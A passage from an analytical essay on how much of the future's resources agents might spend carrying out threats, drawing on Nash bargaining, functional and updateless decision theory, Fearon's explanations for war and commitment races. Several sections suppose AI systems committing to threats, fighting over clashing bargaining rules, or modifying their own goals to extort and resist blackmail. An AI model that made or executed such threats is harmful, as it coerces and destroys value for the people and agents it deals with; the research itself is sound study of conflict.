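Other readers have mostly accepted the danger. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one reader granted that threats could destroy most of the future's value, and took this as a reason to make society better at improving itself instead of aiming for an ideal it would probably miss. Moorhouse, replying to someone else, said that he and MacAskill had left negative futures out of the series to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures were very unlikely.

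### What the threat share depends on

Moorhouse and MacAskill show that threats could matter enormously, but they give no probability that anyone will carry out threats on a large scale. They consider what would follow if executed threats used a small but meaningful fraction of future resources, but they don't estimate that fraction, and they admit that they have not studied the issue closely. They also mention that some decision theories (accounts of how a rational agent should choose) may leave agents more vulnerable to threats, but they don't explore the point.

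The missing quantity is the threat share *f*, the fraction of all future resources that agents spend on carrying out threats. It can be broken down as follows:

*f* = *n* × *m* × *q* × *x* × *s*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | The number of conflicts between parties over the whole future |
| *m* | The fraction of conflicts in which one party threatens another |
| *q* | The refusal rate, or the fraction of targets that do not give in |
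| *x* | The fraction of refused threats that the threatener carries out |
| *s* | The average share of all future resources used to carry out one threat |

To take invented numbers, suppose there are a million conflicts and 1 in 100 leads to a threat, which makes 10,000 threats. If a tenth of the targets refuse, and threateners follow through in a tenth of those cases, they carry out 100 threats. If each of these uses a hundred-thousandth of all future resources, the threat share is 0.1%. This breakdown is meant to organise the disagreements and is not a published model. It leaves out resources surrendered to threateners or used for defence. The value destroyed by a given threat share also depends on the harm ratio.

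The factors affect one another, so halving one may not halve the total. For example, a more credible commitment makes a threatener more likely to follow through, but it may also persuade more targets to give in. Larger threats use more resources, but targets may be less willing to refuse them.

The refusal rate has an especially uncertain effect on the number of executed threats. Nobody has to carry out a threat if every target gives in, and threateners have little reason to make threats if they know that every target will refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes threats as pointless in a population that never gives in and is quick to punish extortionists. Suppose that a fraction *q* of targets refuse, and that the number of threats is proportional to the fraction who would give in, 1 − *q*. The number of refused threats is then proportional to *q*(1 − *q*). It is highest when half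 of all targets refuse, and falls to about a third of that level when either 10% or 90% refuse. On these assumptions, executed threats are most common when many targets refuse but threateners still have a good chance of finding one who will give in.

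## The view that capable agents would rarely carry out threats

An executed threat usually means that the threatener wrongly expected the target to give in. Sceptics about the danger think capable agents would rarely make this mistake, because they would predict one another well and could reliably make binding commitments. Almost every conflict would then end with the target giving in or with no threat being made. The threat share would stay close to zero even if the future contained a vast number of conflicts.

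### Reasoning backwards from the last move

The simplest argument uses backward induction, which solves a game by working back from the last move to the first. At each move, we assume the player will do whatever is best for them from that point on.

In Baumann's example, Alice would not carry out her threat if Bob refused, because pressing the button would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. Bob foresees this, so he refuses and keeps the $1,000 she demanded. Alice foresees his refusal, so she has no reason to threaten him.

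Ellsberg analysed threats with a similar game, in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts this or punishes it. The threatener has to make the punishment plausible enough for the threat to work, and Bob doesn't need much convincing. He loses $1,000 by paying and $10,000 if Alice presses the button, so he does better to pay if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she will press it. Backward induction therefore protects him only if he is at least 90% sure that she will back down. If he considered the harm a million times worse than the concession, a one-in-a-million doubt would be enough to make him pay.

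The payoffs may also leave out some of Alice's reasons to press the button. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that carrying out a threat can show ruthlessness and make her later threats more credible. Baumann is far from certain, but he still expects the effect on her reputation to hurt her in most cases, because other agents become less willing to cooperate with someone who makes threats.

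### When both sides can commit

Backward induction no longer protects Bob if Alice can bind herself. Suppose she installs a device that presses the button unless he pays. If he can inspect the device before he decides, he will pay. But if Bob moves first and binds himself to refuse, in a way that Alice can verify, a threat would cost her $500 and gain her nothing, so she won't make one.

The order of the commitments determines who ends up with the $1,000, but nobody loses $10,000 either way. The threat share is zero in both cases, because the refusal rate *q* is zero if Alice commits first, and the fraction of conflicts that lead to threats, *m*, is zero if Bob does.

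This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on goodwill. Even if Alice is completely selfish, carrying out a threat leaves her worse off than never making it, so she will avoid that outcome if she can foresee it.

It is much harder to say which side would win. Baumann considers two agents who can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might predict that the target would refuse, and leave it alone. Or the threatener could just as plausibly commit to following through, and the target would predict this and give in. Baumann finds no obvious solution, and he can't tell whether better prediction helps threateners or targets in general.

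Being the worse predictor may be an advantage. Suppose an AI can predict a human perfectly, but the human can't see how the AI works. The human can make a commitment that the AI will recognise and have to adapt to, but the AI can't prove its own commitments to the human.

All of this assumes that one side commits first and the other finds out in time. If Alice installs her device while Bob is binding himself to refuse, and neither knows what the other has done, the device will destroy his money. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* says that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but that several common arguments for this are overconfident. It notes that agents who are uncertain about each other can think a conflict worth risking beforehand, even if they all regret it afterwards.

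### Nash's model of threats that nobody carries out

The idea that threats can matter without being executed goes back to the early years of game theory. John Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which threats can play a role. In his model, the players choose their own threats, and the bargaining has three steps:

1. Each player chooses what it will do if they fail to agree, and must then stick to this.
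2. Knowing both threats, each player states how much it demands.
3. If the two demands are compatible, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise both carry out their threats.

Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains, measured from what each would get if both carried out their threats. If the players value every dollar equally and can pay each other, this means splitting equally whatever the agreement saves. Let *M* be the most money they can have between them, and let *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> be what Alice and Bob would have if talks failed. Alice then gets

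*d*<sub>A</sub> + (*M* − *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>) / 2 = (*M* + *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>) / 2

Only the difference between *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> affects how they divide the money. A player therefore gains from making a threat even if carrying it out would hurt that player, as long as it would hurt the other player more.

In the button example, *M* is $20,000. If Alice threatens to press the button and they fail to agree, she is left with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. An agreement saves $10,500, and each gets half of that on top of what they would have without it. Bob could also have the button described earlier, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. The last row of the table assumes that he can go into debt.

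| Threats | Alice if talks fail | Bob if talks fail | Alice after agreement | Bob after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice's button | $9,500 | $0 | $14,750 | $5,250 |
| Both buttons | $7,500 | −$1,000 | $14,250 | $5,750 |

Alice's button costs Bob $4,750 even though she never presses it, and his own button recovers $500 of that. The total stays at $20,000 because the threats only change how Alice and Bob divide it.

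In this respect, the model supports the sceptics. But it also gives agents who expect to bargain this way a reason to invent worse and worse ways of hurting one another, even if they never intend to use them. If talks did fail, the harm would be greater. Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer, discusses this incentive in the LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. The post concerns the "CoCo value" (short for cooperative-competitive), which gives the same division as Nash's model when two players can pay each other. Suppose a player acquires an option that it doesn't care about, but that its opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid. The player can then demand $500 for not using it.

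The model also needs a reason why talks wouldn't fail. Both players might demand so much that no agreement is possible and neither could do better by changing only its own demand, which makes this outcome an equilibrium too. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, formalise a suggestion that Nash made, but didn't pursue, for choosing among the equilibria. They extend the reasoning to players who interact indefinitely and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off game. In the one-off game, Alice would prefer to drop her threat as soon as talks had failed, so something outside the model has to hold her to it.

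### Refusing every threat

In Nash's model, the target gives in, but some decision theorists think a sufficiently rational target would refuse all extortion. A threatener who predicted this would gain nothing by making a threat, so the target would keep its resources and suffer no harm. However, refusal looks irrational once a threat has been made.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a case called mechanical blackmail to defend refusing to pay. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1 million if it became public. She writes a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself. She predicts the victim's behaviour perfectly and runs the program only if she expects to be paid. The victim receives a letter saying the program is running.

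Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects, while evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Both recommend paying the blackmailer, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. She knows this, so she can safely blackmail people who follow either theory. These people would gladly pay beforehand for a way to commit themselves to refusing.

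Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure. It recommends the output with the best overall results, including its effect on anyone who predicts that procedure. If the blackmailer predicts that the victim's procedure leads to payment, she sends the letter and the victim loses $1,000. If she predicts refusal, she doesn't send it. The victim should therefore refuse, even after receiving the letter.

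Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends choosing the best policy before considering any observations, and then following it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) explains how an agent using this theory would treat a similar threat. The agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is really observing the threat or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction. It refuses in both cases, so a blackmailer who predicts this correctly does not threaten it.

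Yudkowsky and Soares use another case to separate the causal and evidential theories. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cause $1 million of damage. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and may then send a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or if there are termites and the homeowner won't. Paying would be good news, because it would mean the house was safe, so an evidential agent pays. But paying has no effect on the termites, so agents who follow the other theories keep the money.

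| Decision theory | Mechanical blackmail | Termite letter |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Pay | Refuse |
| Evidential | Pay | Pay |
| Functional | Refuse | Refuse |
| Updateless | Refuse | Refuse |

Whether the evidential agent pays in the blackmail case depends on timing. Baumann expects evidential reasoners to consider whether refusing would make it more likely that nobody had threatened them. Once the letter has arrived, refusing can't be evidence that it never came, but it could still be evidence about future blackmailers.

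### What happens when predictions fail

With a perfect predictor, refusal costs nothing. With an imperfect one, some blackmailers will wrongly expect payment, and their threats will be carried out by the program. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an error rate of 0.09%. Someone who always refuses loses $1 million in 0.09% of cases, or $900 on average, while someone who always pays loses $1,000. Refusal is still slightly better, but it stops being better once the error rate exceeds 0.1%. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which the agent should pay, which appears to be a slip for 0.11%.)

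Refusal is generally the better policy only if the share of threateners who would misjudge the target is smaller than the target's loss from conceding divided by its loss from the harm. This condition is hard to meet when the harm is enormous. If a target considers the harm a million times worse than the concession, it should refuse only if fewer than one in a million threateners would misjudge it. The condition is easier to meet if giving in would invite further demands.

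The error rate also determines how often harm occurs. If targets always refuse, threateners will make threats only when they mistakenly expect the target to give in, and those who have committed to carrying out their threats will carry out every one. At an error rate of 0.09%, that is 9 executed threats in every 10,000 encounters. The sceptics' view therefore depends on threateners predicting refusal very accurately, as well as on targets refusing very reliably.

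### The same reasoning can help threateners

Functional decision theory also makes it easier for an agent to keep a commitment it would later prefer to break. In a case Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal, but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Causal and evidential agents would see no reason to pay once they were safe. The driver realises this and leaves them behind, but gives the lift to a functional agent because it would pay.

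Baumann suggests that a purely causal agent might be equally unable to commit to carrying out a threat, so targets could ignore it. But an agent that can keep a promise even when doing so harms it might also be able to carry out a threat that harms it. Suppose Alice threatens Bob. Her best policy is to follow through if she expects him to predict her policy and adapt to it, but his best policy is to refuse if he expects the same of her. The theory doesn't settle which of them should adapt, so it can't guarantee that Alice will adapt to Bob's refusal.

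Baumann also gives a more hopeful argument, which applies to updateless agents. Such an agent might reason that, before it knew its place in the world, it was as likely to be a target as a threatener. If its decisions are closely correlated with those of similar agents, choosing to extort means that they will extort too. Since payments only move money and executed threats destroy it, the agent would prefer that nobody made threats, and might refrain even when it could profit. This works only if the correlation is strong, because an agent with no reason to think that others reason as it does can still gain from extortion.

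### Is refusal rational, and does it matter?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that refusing to give in to blackmail can be irrational. Suppose you could avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you were certain that you would never face such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Being the kind of person who refuses might have prevented the threat, but you have already received it, so you can no longer choose to avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

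Schwarz also questions the claim that agents who follow functional decision theory do better. Among people who have already received a threat, those who pay do much better than those who refuse. Functional agents do better only if we also count the threats they avoid, and they avoid threats only if others know how they will respond. They would do worse in a world where someone set out to punish them for following the theory.

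The sceptics don't need to win this philosophical dispute, because an agent can refuse threats for other reasons. As Schwarz points out, a causal agent who is proud or vengeful enough may prefer ruin to submission. Blackmailers who know this will avoid that agent just as they would avoid a functional one. The threat share depends on whether targets refuse and whether threateners expect them to.

### Who has to believe in the refusal

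A policy of refusal deters only those who know about it and believe it. Suppose Alice has to bind herself before learning what Bob will do. She gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he refuses, so a threat is worth making if she thinks the chance of refusal is less than two in three. Even if Bob is certain to refuse, Alice will make the threat if she puts the chance at one in two, and the device will carry it out.

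Bob can't solve this problem just by announcing his policy. Baumann notes that targets have an interest in claiming they will never give in, whether or not this is true. A rational threatener will therefore believe such a claim only as far as the evidence supports it. A public announcement can provide some evidence if breaking it would damage the target's reputation. But the target then has more to lose by giving in, and a threatener who never hears the announcement won't be deterred.

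An agent that refuses to give in to threats also needs a way to tell threats from trade. One test that doesn't depend on a baseline is whether the target would be better off if everyone knew that it never accepted proposals of that kind. Bob would be better off if everyone knew that he never paid extortion, whereas a baker would be worse off if everyone knew that he never sold bread. But the test can justify refusal by both sides of a dispute.

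In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Each would benefit from being known never to swerve, so each can regard the other's insistence on going straight as a threat to be resisted. If both always refuse to give in to threats, they crash.

### Refusing only as often as necessary

Yudkowsky has proposed a milder rule that would make crashes less common. Under this rule, the target sometimes gives in, but not often enough for the threatener to profit.

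Suppose one player proposes how to divide $10, and neither gets anything if the other rejects it. If the second player thinks an equal split is fair but is offered $4, they could accept with a probability of slightly less than 5/6. The proposer would keep $6 if the offer were accepted, but would get slightly less than $5 on average, which is worse than offering an equal split. This rule doesn't require the players to agree about what is fair, and a proposer who makes an honest mistake will usually still get a deal.

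In one version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5 points, and the one who swerves loses 1. If they crash, each loses 100. If they toss a coin to decide who swerves, each averages 2 points. If one driver instead threatens to go straight whatever the other does, and the other swerves 97% of the time, the 3% chance of a crash lowers the threatening driver's average to 1.85 points, which is less than the coin toss gives.

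The rule lets the target give in much less often when the threatener would lose little by carrying out the threat. If Alice loses $500 by pressing the button, Bob has to refuse more than two-thirds of the time to make her demand for $1,000 unprofitable. If she loses only $50, he has to refuse more than 95% of the time. If she loses $5,000, he has to refuse only slightly more than a sixth of the time.

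If threateners understand the rule, they will have no reason to make threats, and Bob will rarely need to use it. If they don't, it prevents only some of the harm that a strict policy of refusal would cause. Bob also has to know what Alice stands to gain and lose to tell how often he has to refuse.

### Bargaining rules that resist threats

A different approach is to change how agents divide the gains from an agreement, so that a nastier threat no longer earns a larger share. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor objects to threats that a player would choose only because the opponent dislikes them. A player who made such a threat would regret it if talks failed. Diffractor suggests starting negotiations from a fallback in which each player does what is best for itself, given what the other is doing. In the button example, Alice would leave the button alone if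 talks failed, so she and Bob would each keep $10,000.

Many games have more than one such fallback, and the suggestion leaves open which to use. One commenter also doubted the reasoning behind it. An agent that chooses its policy in advance could rationally adopt the harsher fallback, because that improves the bargain it can expect.

Diffractor's later proposal is the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". In a two-player game, it assumes that the players value money equally and can pay each other. Imagine first that Alice acts before Bob, who will then simply do whatever is best for himself. She can pay him to do something else, but has to leave him at least as well off as he could make himself. The most she can get is

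*S*<sub>A</sub> = the highest value, over all her actions, of (the largest total they can then reach − the most Bob could then get for himself)

*S*<sub>B</sub> is the same quantity with their roles reversed. If Alice goes first, she gets *S*<sub>A</sub>. If Bob goes first, he gets *S*<sub>B</sub> and she gets the rest of the largest possible total, *M*. Her ROSE value is the average of the two:

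(*M* + *S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub>) / 2

In the button example, if Alice leaves the button alone, the total is $20,000 and Bob can keep $10,000, which leaves $10,000 for her. If she presses it, the total falls to $9,500 and Bob has nothing, which leaves $9,500 for her. *S*<sub>A</sub> is the larger amount, $10,000. If Bob goes first, he can get the total of $20,000 minus the $10,000 that Alice could keep by leaving the button alone, so *S*<sub>B</sub> is also $10,000. Each of them ends up with $10,000. Alice gains nothing from the button, whereas she gained $4,750 from it in Nash's model.

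The ROSE value is designed to satisfy a condition called threat resistance, which requires that no player's outcome change if everyone is given buttons that destroy other players' value without the presser losing anything. Diffractor proved that the ROSE value meets this condition and gives every player at least as much as that player could guarantee alone. When one player can act and the other can only pay, it is the only solution that meets both conditions and three others: the players waste nothing, adding a duplicate of an existing action changes nothing, and the player who can act never loses by gaining more options.

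These results don't cover conditional threats, which matter most here. Suppose Alice can install the device that presses the button unless Bob hands over $1,000, and handing over the money counts as one of Bob's moves in the game. If she installs it first, Bob does best by paying and keeping $9,000. The total is still $20,000, so *S*<sub>A</sub> rises to $11,000. *S*<sub>B</sub> stays at $10,000, and Alice's ROSE value becomes $10,500. She gains half of what she demands, and the same is true of any larger demand, up to everything Bob owns. Once the threatened harm is bad enough to make him pay, making it worse doesn't help her, but threatening him is still profitable. The discussion that followed the proposal produced a successor that provably avoids this problem but still needed a lot of work.

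When the proposal appeared, Diffractor also had not proved that the ROSE value is the only reasonable threat-resistant solution in general, or extended it to players with private information. If players can't pay each other, a game may have several ROSE solutions, and the players could disagree about which to use. Diffractor had not proved that every such game has a ROSE solution.

Even a perfect rule would work only if both players accepted it. Alice gets $14,750 under Nash's solution and $10,000 under the ROSE value, so she has a reason to insist on Nash's. As *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out, agents can agree that conflict is wasteful while insisting on different ways to avoid it. If Alice has committed to one rule and Bob to the other, they won't reach an agreement, and she will have to press the button.

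## Why capable agents might still carry out threats

Wars pose the same puzzle as executed threats. Fighting is destructive, so both sides would be better off agreeing in advance to the result they expect. Yet wars recur, and irrational leaders are only part of the reason. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked what could stop even rational leaders from reaching such an agreement. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, applies Fearon's answer to powerful AI systems. Clifton counts executed threats as the same kind of waste, because a threatener who follows through uses up resources to do the harm and may also face retaliation or legal action.

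Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two parties who have to divide $100. Instead of agreeing, they can fight at a cost of $20 each, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose A would win with probability *p*, and fighting would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured as shares of the prize. Both then prefer peace if A's share lies between

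*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>

A division that both sides prefer to fighting always exists if fighting causes losses, the prize can be divided and neither side likes to gamble. Fearon considers three reasons why rational parties might fight anyway. They may have private information and a motive to misstate it, be unable to commit to an agreement, or be unable to divide what they are fighting over.

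### What the threatener does not know

If both parties in Fearon's example were certain of winning, each would value fighting at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. Fully rational parties with the same information should agree about the odds, so they would disagree like this only if at least one had private information. But private information can't be the whole explanation, because both would gain from sharing it.

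But each party also wants a larger share, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders expected Russia to talk this way whether or not it meant to fight, so the warning had little effect on them. A government can make its word more believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops. But Fearon points out that such a signal often works because it creates a real risk of war.

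Alice faces the same problem when she wonders whether Bob will refuse her demand. As an illustration, suppose she meets many people with Bob's payoffs, and that a fraction *q* of them will refuse to pay $1,000. She can't tell which ones, and she has bound herself to press the button whenever someone refuses. Her average gain from a threat, in dollars, is

1000(1 − *q*) − 500*q*

As before, threats pay if *q* is below two-thirds. If 30% of targets refuse, Alice gains an average of $550 per threat. But she also carries out 30% of her threats, each time destroying $10,000 of the target's money and $500 of her own. On average, a target loses $3,700. Alice regrets every execution, but she judged the odds correctly and would choose the same policy again.

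Alice could avoid executions by demanding less. Powell (2006) describes states facing this choice as trading off risk against return. The more a state offers, the more likely the other is to accept, but the less the first state keeps. The refusal rates in the next table are invented, and the last column includes Alice's own losses.

| Alice's demand | Targets who refuse | Alice's average gain | Average amount destroyed per threat |
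|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0% | $200 | $0 |
| $1,000 | 30% | $550 | $3,150 |
| $3,000 | 50% | $1,250 | $5,250 |
| $5,000 | 80% | $600 | $8,400 |

Alice does best by demanding $3,000, even though half her targets will refuse. If she knew exactly how much each target would pay, she would demand that amount and never press the button. Fearon proves a similar result for states. Under very broad conditions, a state's best demand carries some risk of war if the state can't learn how costly its rival considers war and its own costs of war are not too high.

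### Counterthreats

Bob's own button destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. *Factors of extortion scenarios* explains that if Bob is certain to retaliate, the effect is the same as if Alice's button cost her $2,500 and him $11,000. Her potential gain falls from 200% of what she risks to 40%.

At a demand of $1,000, Alice can now expect to profit from threats only if fewer than about 29% of targets refuse, down from 67%. The next table again uses invented refusal rates and assumes that Alice makes a threat only if she expects to profit.

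| Targets who refuse | Alice's average gain without counterthreat | Amount destroyed per encounter | Alice's average gain with counterthreat | Amount destroyed per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $850 | $1,050 | $650 | $1,350 |
| 20% | $700 | $2,100 | $300 | $2,700 |
| 30% | $550 | $3,150 | No threat | $0 |
| 60% | $100 | $6,300 | No threat | $0 |
| 70% | No threat | $0 | No threat | $0 |

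The counterthreat prevents all the harm when 30% or 60% of targets refuse. When only 10% or 20% refuse, threats are still profitable, and each execution destroys $13,500 instead of $10,500. A counterthreat can therefore make threats less common but more destructive when carried out.

Bob also has to convince Alice that he would retaliate. Once she has pressed her button, he would lose another $1,000 by pressing his and recover nothing. Baumann thinks people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. A target could also punish anyone who makes a threat, even if they never carry it out. But no counterthreat can deter Alice if she committed to her threat before she learned of it.

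### Could inspection remove the uncertainty?

Computer programs may be able to reveal themselves to each other far more fully than people can. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) suggests that artificial general intelligences could make copies of themselves for others to examine. If Alice could read each target's intentions this way, she would threaten only those who would give in, and would never have to carry out a threat.

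Targets might even volunteer the information. Suppose each one can prove how it would respond to a threat. Those who would refuse to give in have a reason to prove it, because Alice will then leave them alone. Once they do, she can infer that anyone who stays silent would give in. Economists call this process unravelling.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case in which unravelling fails. Two countries dispute a territory, and one doesn't know whether the other's army is strong. The second country does have a strong army and could prove it by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places in its defences is weak. Its rival won't attack the weak point if it has to guess where it is, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. The strong country therefore keeps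 the inspectors out. If the rival thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little territory, and the two countries go to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that agents disclose information conditionally. The strong country would admit inspectors only if its rival had committed to a particular agreement and could not exploit what it learned. They prove that agents with this ability can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium, as long as each gets at least as much as it could expect if the others tried to punish it. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

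They also show how programs could do this in practice. Each program has to predict whether the other will cooperate, but that depends on the other's prediction of the first, which creates an endless loop. Their algorithm breaks the loop by giving each program a small chance of cooperating without checking, which makes the programs slightly exploitable. To protect secrets, the agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies read each other's code and report only what both agents have agreed to reveal. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

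This is strong evidence that private information need not cause conflict between ideal agents, but weaker evidence about what real agents will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no present-day institution or AI system is transparent enough, or good enough at making conditional commitments, to meet their assumptions. An agent would also have to verify that the code it was reading controlled the other agent's behaviour.

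Even ideal agents would have to choose among many efficient outcomes. In the button example, these include Bob keeping all his money and Bob handing over nearly all of it, since Alice could leave him with nothing if he refused. The theorem shows that they can avoid destroying anything, but not which of these outcomes they will choose.

Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why very capable AI systems might fail to disclose what they know:

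- Making themselves more transparent could take time and effort, and they might fall behind their rivals while doing so.
- AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or redesign themselves.
- A vast civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that others could discover it only by running expensive simulations.

The limits on computation could last forever. The other obstacles might disappear as technology matures, but commitments that AI systems made before then could remain in force.

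### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Parties who know everything about each other may still fight if they can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can safely rely on a truce. Or suppose, in the dispute over $100, whoever attacked first would have an 80% chance of winning. Attacking first would be worth $60 to either party, and no split can give both that much.

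A shift in power creates another problem of this kind. Suppose two states share 10 units of income a year for ten years, and a war would cost each of them 10 units. The declining state has an 80% chance of winning a war now, but only a 30% chance from next year on. Fighting now is worth 70 units to it (80% of 100, minus 10). If it waits, it may get all 10 units this year, but after that its rival only has to offer it 17 of the remaining 90 to avoid a war (30% of 90, minus 10). Waiting would therefore give it at most 27 units, so it attacks. Both states would prefer a lasting agreement that gave the declining state 80 units, but the rising state can't commit to honouring one.

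Threats raise a similar difficulty, because Alice still has her button after Bob pays. If she can return with the same demand, ten payments of $1,000 will leave him with nothing. He might pay once if she could promise never to threaten him again, but refuse because she can't. If she has bound herself to follow through, she then carries out the threat.

Capable agents may be much better at solving such problems. Clifton and colleagues suggest that two AI systems could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But they warn that a modest improvement in credibility could lead agents to commit to threats more often and increase total losses from conflict. This could happen even if perfect credibility and disclosure would eliminate conflicts caused by private information or broken promises.

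Human law treats promises and threats differently. Clifton's agenda notes that enforceable contracts seem to have produced large gains from trade, but the law typically doesn't let people commit to a threat by arranging to be locked up if they fail to carry it out. The agenda leaves open how much worse societies would do if anyone could commit to anything.

### Stakes that cannot be divided

Fearon finds a third explanation for war, that some disputes seem to allow no compromise, less convincing than the other two. Two princes can't both sit on the same throne, for example, and a quarrel over the Spanish succession led to the Franco-Prussian War. But states can usually add money or other issues to a bargain, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid wars.

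Clifton's agenda describes a more sophisticated lottery, based on Powell's work. Suppose two countries each value a territory at *d*. The first would win a war for it with probability *p*, and the war would cost each country *c*. Fighting is then worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If both trust the same war simulator, they can run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner. Each has the same chance of getting the territory as it would in a war, but avoids the cost *c*.

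The loser of the simulation could still decide to fight, so the lottery works only if both countries can commit to accepting the result. Agents capable enough to build a trusted simulator may well be able to make that commitment. Indivisible stakes are therefore the least likely of Fearon's three causes to lead such agents to carry out threats.

### Commitment races

The agents discussed so far bargain after learning of each other's existence. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents who may want to bind themselves before then. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins if the other driver can still swerve, so each driver has a reason to do it first. If both throw away their wheels before seeing the other do it, they crash.

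The problem affects agents who choose actions only for their expected consequences. Kokotajlo describes them as both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to anyone who has already made a credible threat. They can therefore gain by committing early and lose by learning about others' commitments.

An agent in such a race can predict another agent's commitments by reasoning about that agent, even before the commitments are made and even if the two have never met. It will then adapt to them. To avoid being influenced this way, it may stop thinking and commit while it still knows very little. Its commitment may then clash with one that another agent made while knowing just as little.

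Agents can end up carrying out threats even if neither is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies severely. One defines a bully as anyone who demands more than Nash's bargaining solution would give them. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same proportion of the most it could hope to gain. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war.

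The version of Chicken described earlier gives a rough illustration of how often this might happen. A driver gets 5 points for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving and −100 for crashing. Drivers who haven't committed toss a coin to decide who swerves, so they average 2 points each. If a driver thinks there is a 2% chance that the other has already thrown away the wheel, throwing away their own is worth 2.9 points on average, compared with 1.94 for waiting. Committing early is better as long as the driver thinks this chance is below about 3%.

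If both drivers reason this way after estimating a 2% chance that the other will commit, they are certain to crash. But if each commits just under 3% of the time and both know this, they crash only about once in 1,200 encounters. In this example, the drivers crash often only if they badly misjudge each other, whereas Alice could carry out 30% of her threats while judging the odds correctly. Commitment races are therefore most dangerous between agents who commit before they have good evidence about each other.

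### Why transparency may not stop a race

Clifton and colleagues argue that incompatible commitments could remain a problem even if agents could disclose information and keep promises perfectly, because agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have done. Transparency can also make races to commit first better or worse. As Clifton notes in the agenda, a country that closely monitors its rival may notice an attempt to build a doomsday device before it is finished. But in a game of chicken, a driver has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

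*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) supports the second point by showing formally that even slight noise in how the second player observes the first player's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. This is somewhat reassuring, because unreliable observation could remove the reason to race to commit first. But an agent might still commit if it overestimates how clearly others can see its commitment.

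An agent can also commit to an action without first predicting what the other agent will do. In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, Baumann asks whether agents who predict each other perfectly would ever have a reason to carry out threats. A reader replied that a threatener could commit to making a threat without first reading the target's code, and that a target could commit to refusing without reading the threatener's. If both did so, the threatener would carry out the threat even though each could have predicted the other.

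Some agents might change their goals instead of making a separate commitment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an advanced AI might do this to become better at bargaining, making threats and resisting blackmail. For this to work, others would need to observe its goals at least partly. An agent that came to value punishment for its own sake would no longer see carrying out a threat as a waste.

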